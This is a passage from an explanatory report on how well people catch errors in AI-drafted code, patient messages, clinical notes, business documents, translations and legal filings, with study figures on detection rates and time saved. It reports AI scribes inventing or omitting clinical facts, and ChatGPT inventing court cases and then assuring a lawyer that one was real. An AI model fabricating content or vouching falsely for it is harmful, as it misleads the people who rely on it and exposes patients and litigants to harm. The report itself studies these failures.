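A traced bug also isn't necessarily a human reviewer's mistake, because a person may never have reviewed the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds that 71% of the agent-written pull requests in its comparison had a recorded review, but only AI agents reviewed 58% of those. People therefore took part in a recorded review for only about 30% of the agent-written pull requests. About a quarter of the comments people left were instructions to an agent. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, so the true share with human review could be higher.

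The amount of review also differs between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) has review records for 51.2% of the pull requests from Copilot's agent but only 5.4% of those from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If one agent's code causes more bugs after merging, the code may be worse or it may have received less review.

Differences in the code itself also complicate the comparison with human work. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, used automatic analysis to compare code from three AI models with code from GitHub projects. The AI code more often contained serious weaknesses such as passwords written directly into the program. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found this weakness less often in AI work, in 0.9% of agents' pull requests compared with 2.2% of people's. Newer models may make the mistake less often, but the studies also examined different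 material. Cotroneo and colleagues analysed functions straight from a model, while a developer or an automatic check may have corrected some of the pull requests before submission.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), at least 64% of the bugs that people found only after merging were detectable from the code available before merging. Researchers collected bugs that developers had confirmed, traced them to the pull requests that introduced them, and had AI agents review those pull requests afresh. The best agent's five most important comments included 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after merging and 79.6% of those they had caught before. The bugs come from GitHub pull requests in general, so these figures aren't specific to AI-written code.

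Tracing finds only bugs that were merged and later fixed, so none of these figures measures the share of defects that human reviewers catch.

### The detection rates side by side

The table lists the studies of AI-written or AI-assisted code in which people had a chance to find defects. In the studies of programming with an assistant, the reviewers are the programmers who submitted the code.

| Study | Reviewers | Minutes | Kind of defect | Detection rate |
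|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors with a median of 5 years' Python experience | Median of 50 taken per review | Planted bugs in short ChatGPT answers | Well below both AI critics; plotted without exact figures |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 Python programmers | About 5 per assertion | Logical errors in AI-written assertions | 49%, with false alarms on 26% of correct ones |
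| Perry and colleagues | 33 people, mostly students | 120 for the whole session | Natural security flaws | Not measured; 3–36% of answers were secure, depending on the task |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professional developers | 120 for two tasks, one with Copilot | Natural security flaws | 7% said their Copilot-assisted code was insecure |
| *From Preventive to Reactive* | 14 participants | One coding session | Security flaws the task didn't mention | 14% caught at least one |
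| *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* | 4 project maintainers | No stated limit | Natural defects that passed automated tests | Unknown |

Only the 7% and the 14% measure roughly the same thing, which is the share of programmers who noticed a security problem in code they had just produced with AI. Even these are only loosely comparable, because one comes from a survey question and the other from what participants did. Both are far below the 49% for assertions, but Kaufman and Murali asked their participants to look for errors and gave them a single line to judge. In Braz and colleagues' experiment on human-written code, many participants found a security flaw only after the researchers told them there was one, which suggests that being asked to look makes a large difference.

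The contractors' result is best compared with the AI critics' results in the same experiment, because they all reviewed the same bugs. Comparing it with older detection rates for human-written code can't show that AI-written code is harder to review. That would require an experiment in which the same people review both kinds of code, with similarly difficult defects and equal time.

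## What happens when clinicians check AI-drafted messages and notes?

Clinicians mainly review AI drafts of replies to patients' messages and notes on patients' visits. Hospital record systems log how long clinicians spend on each, and researchers have tested how well doctors catch known errors in drafts. Figures therefore exist for both checking time and missed errors, though they usually come from different studies.

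### Replies to patients' messages

Many patients can write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website or app connected to their medical record. In hospitals that use AI drafting, a language model drafts a reply to each message, sometimes using extracts from the patient's record. The clinician can edit the draft and send it, or write a reply from scratch.

In early pilots, clinicians did not use most drafts. Staff at nine Colorado clinics used 12% of the 21,323 drafts GPT-4 wrote for them (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*). For example, one patient described a yellowish discharge from the nose, and the draft raised the possibility of leaking cerebrospinal fluid. The researchers thought that reply might suit a neurosurgery clinic, but not the clinic that received the message.

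The time savings in these pilots were small or absent. Garcia and colleagues studied 162 clinicians and found no change in the time they spent reading messages or writing replies, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The same review reports that Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies. Clinicians in a New York University study saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing drafts might offset the gain, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

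Unused drafts may explain some of this. In Colorado, staff left about seven drafts unused for each one they used. If they spent five seconds looking at each unused draft, the one they used would have to save more than 36 seconds for them to gain any time overall. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which probably describes the same New York study, reports that the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

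Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) goes further and suggests that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, using a tool that compares AI replies with real ones. The comparison can show how much a doctor would have to change but not how long the changes would take, so it is weaker evidence about time than the hospital logs.

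Many clinicians nevertheless felt that the drafts helped. In Garcia and colleagues' pilot, scores for task load and work exhaustion fell even though the time didn't. Of the clinicians Yan and colleagues surveyed, 72% thought drafts could reduce mental effort, but only 41% thought they could reduce time spent on messages. In Colorado, 11 of 12 nurses said they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians, who may receive more complex messages.

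*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch even when it takes as long, so clinicians who report feeling less burdened haven't necessarily saved time.

### Errors that doctors left in replies

The best-known test of how well doctors check these drafts is a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and others, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, and only one physician dealt with all four.

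According to another summary, by the medical reference service epocrates, physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error. If the percentages are the range across the four drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each draft unedited, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in place. An edited draft is therefore poor evidence that the physician caught the error.

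After the test, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Clinicians who had used drafts in their own work were more sceptical. In Colorado, 28% of physicians and advanced practice clinicians agreed that the risk of giving incorrect information was minimal. Clinicians in live pilots also seem to send fewer drafts unedited. Hu and colleagues report that in a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

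Doctors who ignore most drafts may discard many faulty ones without correcting them. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what happens when a doctor works from a faulty draft than of how many faulty replies reach patients. It also used only four faulty drafts, so the detection rate depends heavily on how hard those four errors were to spot.

The consequences depend on how often drafts are dangerous. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors worked from all 100 drafts and caught a third of the dangerous ones, they would miss four or five. This estimate combines results from different specialties, and doctors may notice life-threatening errors more readily than the errors in the simulation.

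### How an AI scribe writes a visit note

An AI scribe drafts the note that a clinician would otherwise write about a visit. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A microphone records the conversation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it, showing who said what. A language model then selects the clinically relevant parts and arranges them into a draft, sometimes using information from the patient's record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft before it enters the record. Producing the draft takes about a minute for a 15-minute visit.

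Errors can arise in both the transcript and the summary. One speech-recognition system, for example, wrote "ten minutes" when the instruction was to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested five digital scribes on recordings of 14 simulated visits. In the four that produced full transcripts, about a fifth of the transcript errors reached the note. The language model apparently corrected or left out the rest, but it also lost information that the transcript had recorded correctly.

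### Time spent on notes

Few studies measure how long clinicians take to edit an AI scribe's draft. O'Kane and colleagues cite an average of 4.5 minutes per note in simulations. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed breakdown in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. They filmed nine Ontario physicians seeing people who played patients, with and without an AI scribe.

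Murray and colleagues report that scribes cut documentation time by 69%, from 329 seconds to 100. But this measure includes only typing, handwriting and pasting, not the time physicians spent reading the draft. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Without a scribe, physicians spent 194 seconds on the note during the visit and 155 seconds afterwards. With a scribe, the total fell from 349 seconds to 209, a reduction of 40%, not 69%. The encounter itself shortened by less, because physicians typed while they talked with the patient. It took 861 seconds with a scribe and 923 without, and this difference wasn't significant. Physicians also saw different cases in the two conditions, in a fixed order, so some of the differences may come from the cases.

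In this simulation, scribes mainly moved work from the visit to afterward. A doctor may value looking at the patient instead of the keyboard, but measuring time doesn't capture that benefit.

Randomised trials in real clinics also found modest savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians to use one of two scribes or work as usual. According to a summary by JoVE, a scientific publisher, physicians using Nabla spent 9.5% less time in notes than the control group, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds in the control group, so the scribe saved about 23 seconds per note.

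The other trial found a larger effect. Researchers randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Each wave started using the tool at a different time, and those still waiting served as a comparison, a design called a stepped wedge. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day without any loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

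Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health, who co-authored a paper related to the trials, says the time saved across both trials was 7 to 22 minutes a day. Singh warns that some of these figures may be too high because they rely on time logs from Epic, a widely used record system.

Larger studies without random assignment give similar results. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes research by Rotenstein and colleagues on 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 adopted scribes. Adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the system, but the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

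Estimates of the time digital scribes save depend heavily on whether a study has a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reports that, among 3,442 physicians, time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users. The users' times alone would suggest that the scribe saved 30 seconds per note, but subtracting the 18-second drop among non-users leaves about 12. Most of the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed had no control group, and studies whose authors declared financial ties to the product reported savings more consistently.

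AI scribes may save more time in some settings. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that documentation took 73 fewer seconds per patient with scribes, a 28% reduction, though this study didn't assign scribes at random either.

All these time logs include any checking clinicians did inside the record system, but they can't show whether it was enough. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 141 British general practitioners who used scribes. In the survey, 80% said they spent less time on documentation, and 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of it. Some 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less.

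### Omissions and false statements

Omissions are more common than invented information in AI scribes' drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 drafts from their own visits. They found omissions in 18% of drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and inaccurate accounts of what was said in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a scan that the doctor had discussed.

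Researchers who knew exactly what the note should contain found many more errors. When Anderson and colleagues tested five AI scribes, an average of 26.3% of the key clinical facts were missing or wrong, and about three-quarters of these errors were omissions. The error rate was 46% for the free scribe and 17% to 23% for the four commercial ones. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin.

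Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes by having people read aloud scripts based on real visits. They found 127 errors in 31 of the scribes' 44 drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

AI-drafted notes leave information out more often than they invent it, but invented information is more likely to be serious. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures showing that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented information, while 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something the note wrongly left out. Of the invented sentences, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. A clinician who checks only the text of the note could therefore still catch many of the most dangerous errors.

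Biro and colleagues argue that omissions are probably the hardest errors to notice, which is plausible, though their study didn't test it. They reason that a clinician can recognise a false statement on the page, but to notice an omission has to remember what the patient said, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

Physicians may overlook omissions in a draft when they no longer remember those details of the visit, though the evidence is indirect. At UC Davis, physicians typically rated drafts about four hours after the visit and had no concerns about 68% of them, while only 30% of drafts in Biro and colleagues' test were free of errors. The products and the standards for an error also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

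*Ambient scribe in general practice* found that, in ordinary work, the scribe often failed to record the physical examination properly because doctors hadn't described their findings aloud in enough detail. The doctors added findings by hand, but the finished notes still contained fewer symptom details than notes they had written themselves. They apparently missed some omissions during review, unless they decided that those details weren't worth adding. A direct test would be to plant equally serious omissions and false statements in the same drafts and compare how many of each doctors catch.

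The amount of editing is a poor substitute for that test. At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unedited. Since the physicians had no concerns about most of the drafts they rated, many of the unedited ones may have needed no changes.

### The check that removed most errors

The most favourable result for human review comes from a study of an older technology, speech recognition. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers identified the errors at each stage by comparing each version with their own careful transcription of the recording. They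 called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| Version of the note | Notes with at least one clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

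O'Kane and colleagues cite this study as evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors "from 63.6% to 7.8%". Those percentages are the shares of notes with at least one such error, and the number of errors fell even more, by 96%.

Transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 significant errors (91%), and physicians then removed about half of the remaining 41. These are net figures, since reviewers can introduce new errors, and physicians sometimes deleted whole pieces of information. The comparison is also unfair to the physicians, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors.

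Some physicians, however, missed problems that took no medical skill to see. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these blanks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant.

The study doesn't show how much work this accuracy took. Its "physician review time" is the time between the note's return and the physician's signature. The median was over 23 hours, mostly spent waiting. Transcriptionists' median turnaround was about an hour, but that also includes time in a queue.

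Several things could explain why the transcriptionists did so much better than the physicians did in the patient-message simulation. Checking text was their main task, they were trained to do it, and they could compare the text with the recording. Many speech-recognition errors were also easier to see, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", whereas a language model's errors usually appear in fluent, plausible sentences. Some speech-recognition errors were just as hard to see, such as an added "no" that reversed a finding, and the recording would have helped most with those.

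The recording may also explain why missing words were not especially hard to catch in these notes. Their share of errors rose only slightly, from 35% in the software's output to 41% in signed notes. But a missing word often leaves a broken sentence, while a scribe can leave out an allergy without any visible gap.

The physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study caught about half of the significant errors they received, closer to the one-third caught in the message simulation than to the 91% caught by transcriptionists. With an AI scribe, the clinician is usually the only person who checks the note. Zhou and colleagues warned that leaving all the editing to clinicians could lead to more errors if they lacked time to review properly. Some services keep a second reviewer. O'Kane and colleagues describe one in which human scribes reviewed the AI's drafts. Clinicians' after-hours documentation rose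 at first and later fell, but a full account of the time saved would also have to count the scribes' hours.

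## What does it take to check AI-drafted business, legal and scholarly documents?

Business reports, legal briefs and research papers are usually longer than a visit note, and the person checking them may not have seen the events or data they describe. The checks range from looking up a figure or citation to judging whether an argument holds, and they differ greatly in how long they take and how often reviewers get them wrong.

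### How GDPval's experts judged business documents

The most detailed figures for business documents come from GDPval. To build it, Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own past work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished document. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a version of the test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, shows a task that involves making a one-page stage plan for a touring band. To check the plan, a reviewer has to trace every microphone and loudspeaker to a numbered list and compare the result with a page of instructions.

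The judges were other experts in the same occupation. They read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the document. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge rated its version above the professional's. Judges agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The 109 minutes of "review time" is the average time an expert spent the first time they graded a task. This could be longer than an ordinary review takes, because a grader has to get to know a request that the task's owner already understands. It could also be shorter, because a grader can see a professional's version, which makes gaps in the model's version easier to notice, and doesn't have to take responsibility for the document afterwards.

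### The formulas behind 1.12 and 1.39

Let H be the time to do the task by hand, R the review time, M the time the model takes and w its win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time for two ways of working:

- **One attempt, then redo by hand if it fails (1.12 times as fast for GPT-5):** M + R + (1 − w)H
- **New attempts until one passes (1.39 times as fast):** (M + R) / w

The second formula is based on the average number of drafts needed to get one that passes. If each draft has a 39% chance of passing, the expert reviews an average of 1/0.39, or about 2.6, drafts. At 113.5 minutes each, that takes 291 minutes, compared with 404 minutes to do the work by hand.

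Both ways of working start to save time at the same win rate, (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. OpenAI's o4-mini was just above that rate, at 29.1%, and made the work 1.02 or 1.06 times as fast, depending on the way of working. Below that rate, asking for more attempts loses more time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, an expert who kept asking for new attempts would have taken more than twice as long as one who did the work by hand.

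The 1.39 depends on every task having the same chance of success. If the model instead passed 68% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 39%, but the expert would need an average of 651 minutes per task because the hard tasks would take about ten attempts each. In practice, people would give up sooner. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that their formula doesn't account for an expert improving the instructions after each failure and getting faster at reviewing.

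The 1.12 speedup could also be too high, because models won less often on longer tasks, which take the most time to redo. If half of the tasks took 100 minutes and had a 50% win rate, and the rest took 708 minutes and had a 28% win rate, the average time and average win rate would be unchanged, but the speedup would fall to 1.03.

Other assumptions make the estimated speedup of 1.12 too low. The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing drafts rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and preferred the model's version in another 23%. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the speedup would be about 2.2. The formula also leaves out review of the professional's own work, which a manager would often do anyway. If that review also took 109 minutes, the speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.20. The time by hand is uncertain too, since the paper also gives an average of 9.49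 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the speedup to about 1.24.

These adjustments all still assume that reviewers catch every unacceptable draft. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or nearly 2% of all its drafts, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A reviewer who missed half of these would let through about one catastrophic draft in every hundred drafts reviewed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the harm from these mistakes, which could outweigh the time saved in some fields.

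The formulas also leave out the time it takes to write the request. In a separate test, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, and GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out the missing context. Someone who writes a shorter request may therefore spend longer on review and repair.

### Newer GDPval scores

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5. According to Fortune (2025), GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These scores count ties as successes, while the paper's win rate counts only drafts rated better. Counting ties is reasonable here, since few people would redo a draft as good as their own.

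The table shows the results of putting the scores into the two formulas. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 assume the same review time and model time as for GPT-5.

| Model | Success rate | Speedup, one attempt | Speedup, repeated attempts | Review's share of total time, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.75 | 2.52 | 47% |
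| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.32 | 3.02 | 62% |

Most of the expert's time would go into reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, rather than redoing failed ones as with GPT-5, so the estimate depends mainly on whether a review still takes 109 minutes. Experts might read better drafts faster, or they might need longer to find the remaining errors.

The April 2026 score for GPT-5.5 appears to be the latest published comparison with human professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings from Artificial Analysis, which compares models with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, which on the usual scale means judges would prefer its work to GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. That doesn't show how often its work is good enough to use. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include GDPval. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating on the current Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but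 the leaderboard has no human score for comparison.

Businesses are also producing more output that someone may need to check. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that total requests per active business user rose 1.4 times between April and November 2026, and requests to the most capable models rose 3.5 times.

### When people decide how much to check

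GDPval's speedups are calculated for a hypothetical workflow. In experiments where people decide how much to check, the time saved can look larger because they check very little. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave professionals short writing tasks such as press releases and brief reports. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and received grades 18% higher, but 68% of them said they had submitted its first output unedited, which worked because the drafts were good enough.

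Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested management consultants on a task where it didn't work. They deliberately chose a problem that looked like ordinary consulting but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo gives the results:

| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 26.2 min | 60.0% |

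The consultants who had received the overview finished fastest and made the most mistakes. Compared with the group without AI, they would save 1,150 minutes over 100 such tasks but give about 24 more wrong answers. Lijo calculates that AI was worth using on this task only if someone could find and correct a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes, which is only about a quarter longer than doing the whole task without AI.

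On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants using it took 25% less time and produced better work. A consultant who doesn't know whether a task suits GPT-4 can't safely rely on how good the draft looks to decide how much to check.

Some business documents may now need less checking than these experiments suggest. In a test by Lijo, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 briefs, each with nine financial figures for three companies, and made no errors. Given the sample size, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.1%. The result also applies only to copying and calculating figures from company filings, where each figure has a single correct value.

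### Correcting machine translation

Translators have been correcting machine output for decades and call this work post-editing. *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010) timed 12 translators working on documents from the software company Autodesk. Post-editing increased the number of words they translated per hour by an average of 74%, so the same text took 43% less time. Reviewers also found fewer errors in the post-edited text than in text translated from scratch.

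Later studies found gains that varied with the text and the language. In *Post-editing Effort of a Novel with Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Toral, Wieling and Way had six professionals translate parts of a fantasy novel. Compared with translating from scratch, they were 18% more productive when correcting output from an older, statistical system and 36% more productive when correcting output from a neural network. In a 2019 study of financial texts, Läubli and colleagues found a gain of about 60% from German into French but only about 9% into Italian. The finished quality was equal or slightly better.

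Everyday work varies even more. Terribile (2024), in *Is Post-editing Really Faster than Human Translation?*, analysed 90 million words translated by 879 linguists for a translation company. Post-editing was usually faster. The amount of text a translator changed was a poor guide to how long the work took, since a translator may spend a long time on a sentence before leaving it unchanged.

A 36% gain means post-editing takes about 74% as long as translating from scratch, and a 74% gain means it takes about 57% as long. Both shares are much higher than GDPval's 27% for review, but they include correcting the draft as well as reading it. They are also stronger evidence of a saving than GDPval's calculations, because they are measured times for finished work.

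Translation is unusually well suited to human review of AI drafts because the translator can compare each sentence with the original and see what is missing. A doctor checking a visit note usually has to remember what happened during the visit to notice an omission.

An edited translation can be good even if the translator missed most of the machine's errors, because the draft may have had few to begin with. *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by Student Translators* (Yamada, 2019) found that students corrected a smaller share of the errors in neural output than in older statistical output. Yamada suggests that neural systems make errors more like those of a human translator, which are harder to notice. Professionals might do better, but they could have the same problem as machine drafts become more fluent.

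### Trials with law students

Randomised trials in law have mostly tested students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students four tasks, including drafting a complaint and a contract, and randomly decided who could use GPT-4 for each one. Graders didn't know which answers had involved AI. Students finished about 12% to 32% faster with GPT-4, depending on the task, but their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. These times include whatever checking the students chose to do.

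In a second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues examined invented material as well as speed and quality. They compared students working without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, and with Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches a database of real sources before it answers. On the tasks where the tools made a significant difference, productivity rose by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. Both tools also improved quality on most tasks.

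Students without AI submitted about as much invented material as those using Vincent AI, and less than those using o1-preview. These results count only what remained after students checked their work, so they reflect both how often each tool made things up and how often students noticed. The trial still suggests that choosing a tool that makes fewer errors can help more than relying on users to catch them.

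Even when an AI tool searches real sources, its answers need careful checking. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of the answers. Some answers cited real cases that didn't support the claim, so a lawyer who confirmed only that each case existed would have missed the error. These results are two years old, and the products may have improved since.

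### Fabricated citations in court

The most visible failures of review in law are court filings that cite nonexistent cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and trusted its answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 cases by late 2025, and courts have continued to report new ones. Many of these cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a decision, so the total isn't a count of errors that lawyers missed.

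The count also can't show how well lawyers check their work, because nobody records the drafts they correct before filing. The miss rate is the share of fabricated citations in drafts that get through review. Suppose that 1,000 filings each contained one fabricated citation. Lawyers would have missed 10% if they had removed another 9,000 before filing, but half if they had removed only 1,000.

The number that got through is uncertain too, because a case enters the database only if an opponent or judge notices the citation and the court mentions it in a decision. More cases could mean that lawyers have become less careful, that more people use AI, or that courts have started to look. Dividing the cases by all court filings would show how common the problem is, but not the miss rate, since most filings never contained a fabricated citation.

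The cases do show that some people skip checking whether a decision exists, with serious consequences. Anyone with access to a legal database can do this check in a few minutes.

### Errors planted in research papers

Studies of peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a journal publishes it, offer better evidence on how many errors reviewers catch. Medical journals have planted errors in papers and counted how many their reviewers reported. The papers predate AI drafting, so the results provide a baseline for people reviewing other people's work.

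In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who replied mentioned about two of the weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped.

In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and sent them up to three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training made little difference to how many they found.

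Most journals use more than one reviewer. Three reviewers who each found 30% of the errors independently would together find 66%. The true share is probably lower because some errors were much easier to notice than others. The error that Schroter's reviewers reported most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed, because someone who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But that doesn't explain the results for reviewers who didn't recommend rejection. They found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them reported the biased assignment.

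The detection rates are close to the rate in the patient-message simulation, where doctors corrected one-third of the faulty AI-drafted messages. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the experiments show that experts can miss most planted errors even in text written without AI.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

AI has made references to nonexistent work, once rare in research papers, more common. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference and confirmed at least 100 invented references in 51 of them, or about 1%. Several reviewers had assessed each paper.

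Unlike the count of court cases, this count can be turned into a rate because the total number of papers is known. But the 1% is the share of accepted papers with a confirmed invented reference, not the share of invented references that reviewers missed. To calculate that, we would also need to know how many submissions contained invented references and how many of those the reviewers caught. An invented reference shows that the authors failed to check something simple, but not that the paper's results are wrong.

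Reviewers may have good reason not to look up every reference. Each lookup takes only a minute or two, but a paper with 50 references could take up to 100 minutes, more than half of the three hours that Leike allows for a conference review. Authors can check references more easily, since they are supposed to have read the work they cite.

Checking a citation involves confirming that the source supports the claim as well as that it exists. *Quotation Accuracy in Medical Journal Articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined earlier studies that had compared claims with their cited sources. About 25% of the citations misrepresented the source in some way, and about 12% did so seriously. People made these errors long before AI could write papers. Finding them requires reading the relevant part of the source, which takes longer than searching for its title and sometimes requires expertise.

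Judging an argument takes even more work, because there may be no single passage or database entry that settles it. The reviewer has to decide whether the method could answer the question and whether the results justify the conclusion. Baxt and colleagues tested this in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998) by sending an invented paper with deliberate flaws to reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68% did not realise that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

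## Why do reviewers miss errors in AI output?

Reviewers miss many errors in work that people wrote, so missing them in AI output may have nothing to do with AI. Large changes and fast reading make reviewers miss more errors, whoever wrote the work. Researchers have also proposed that reviewers may check too little, trust the system too much, stop noticing errors that have become rare, or face unusually convincing errors. Testing any of these four explanations requires an experiment that varies one and keeps the rest the same.

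### Not looking and not seeing

A reviewer can miss a defect by never examining the passage that contains it, or by examining the passage without recognising the defect. More reading time should reduce the number of unexamined passages but may do little to help the reviewer recognise defects.

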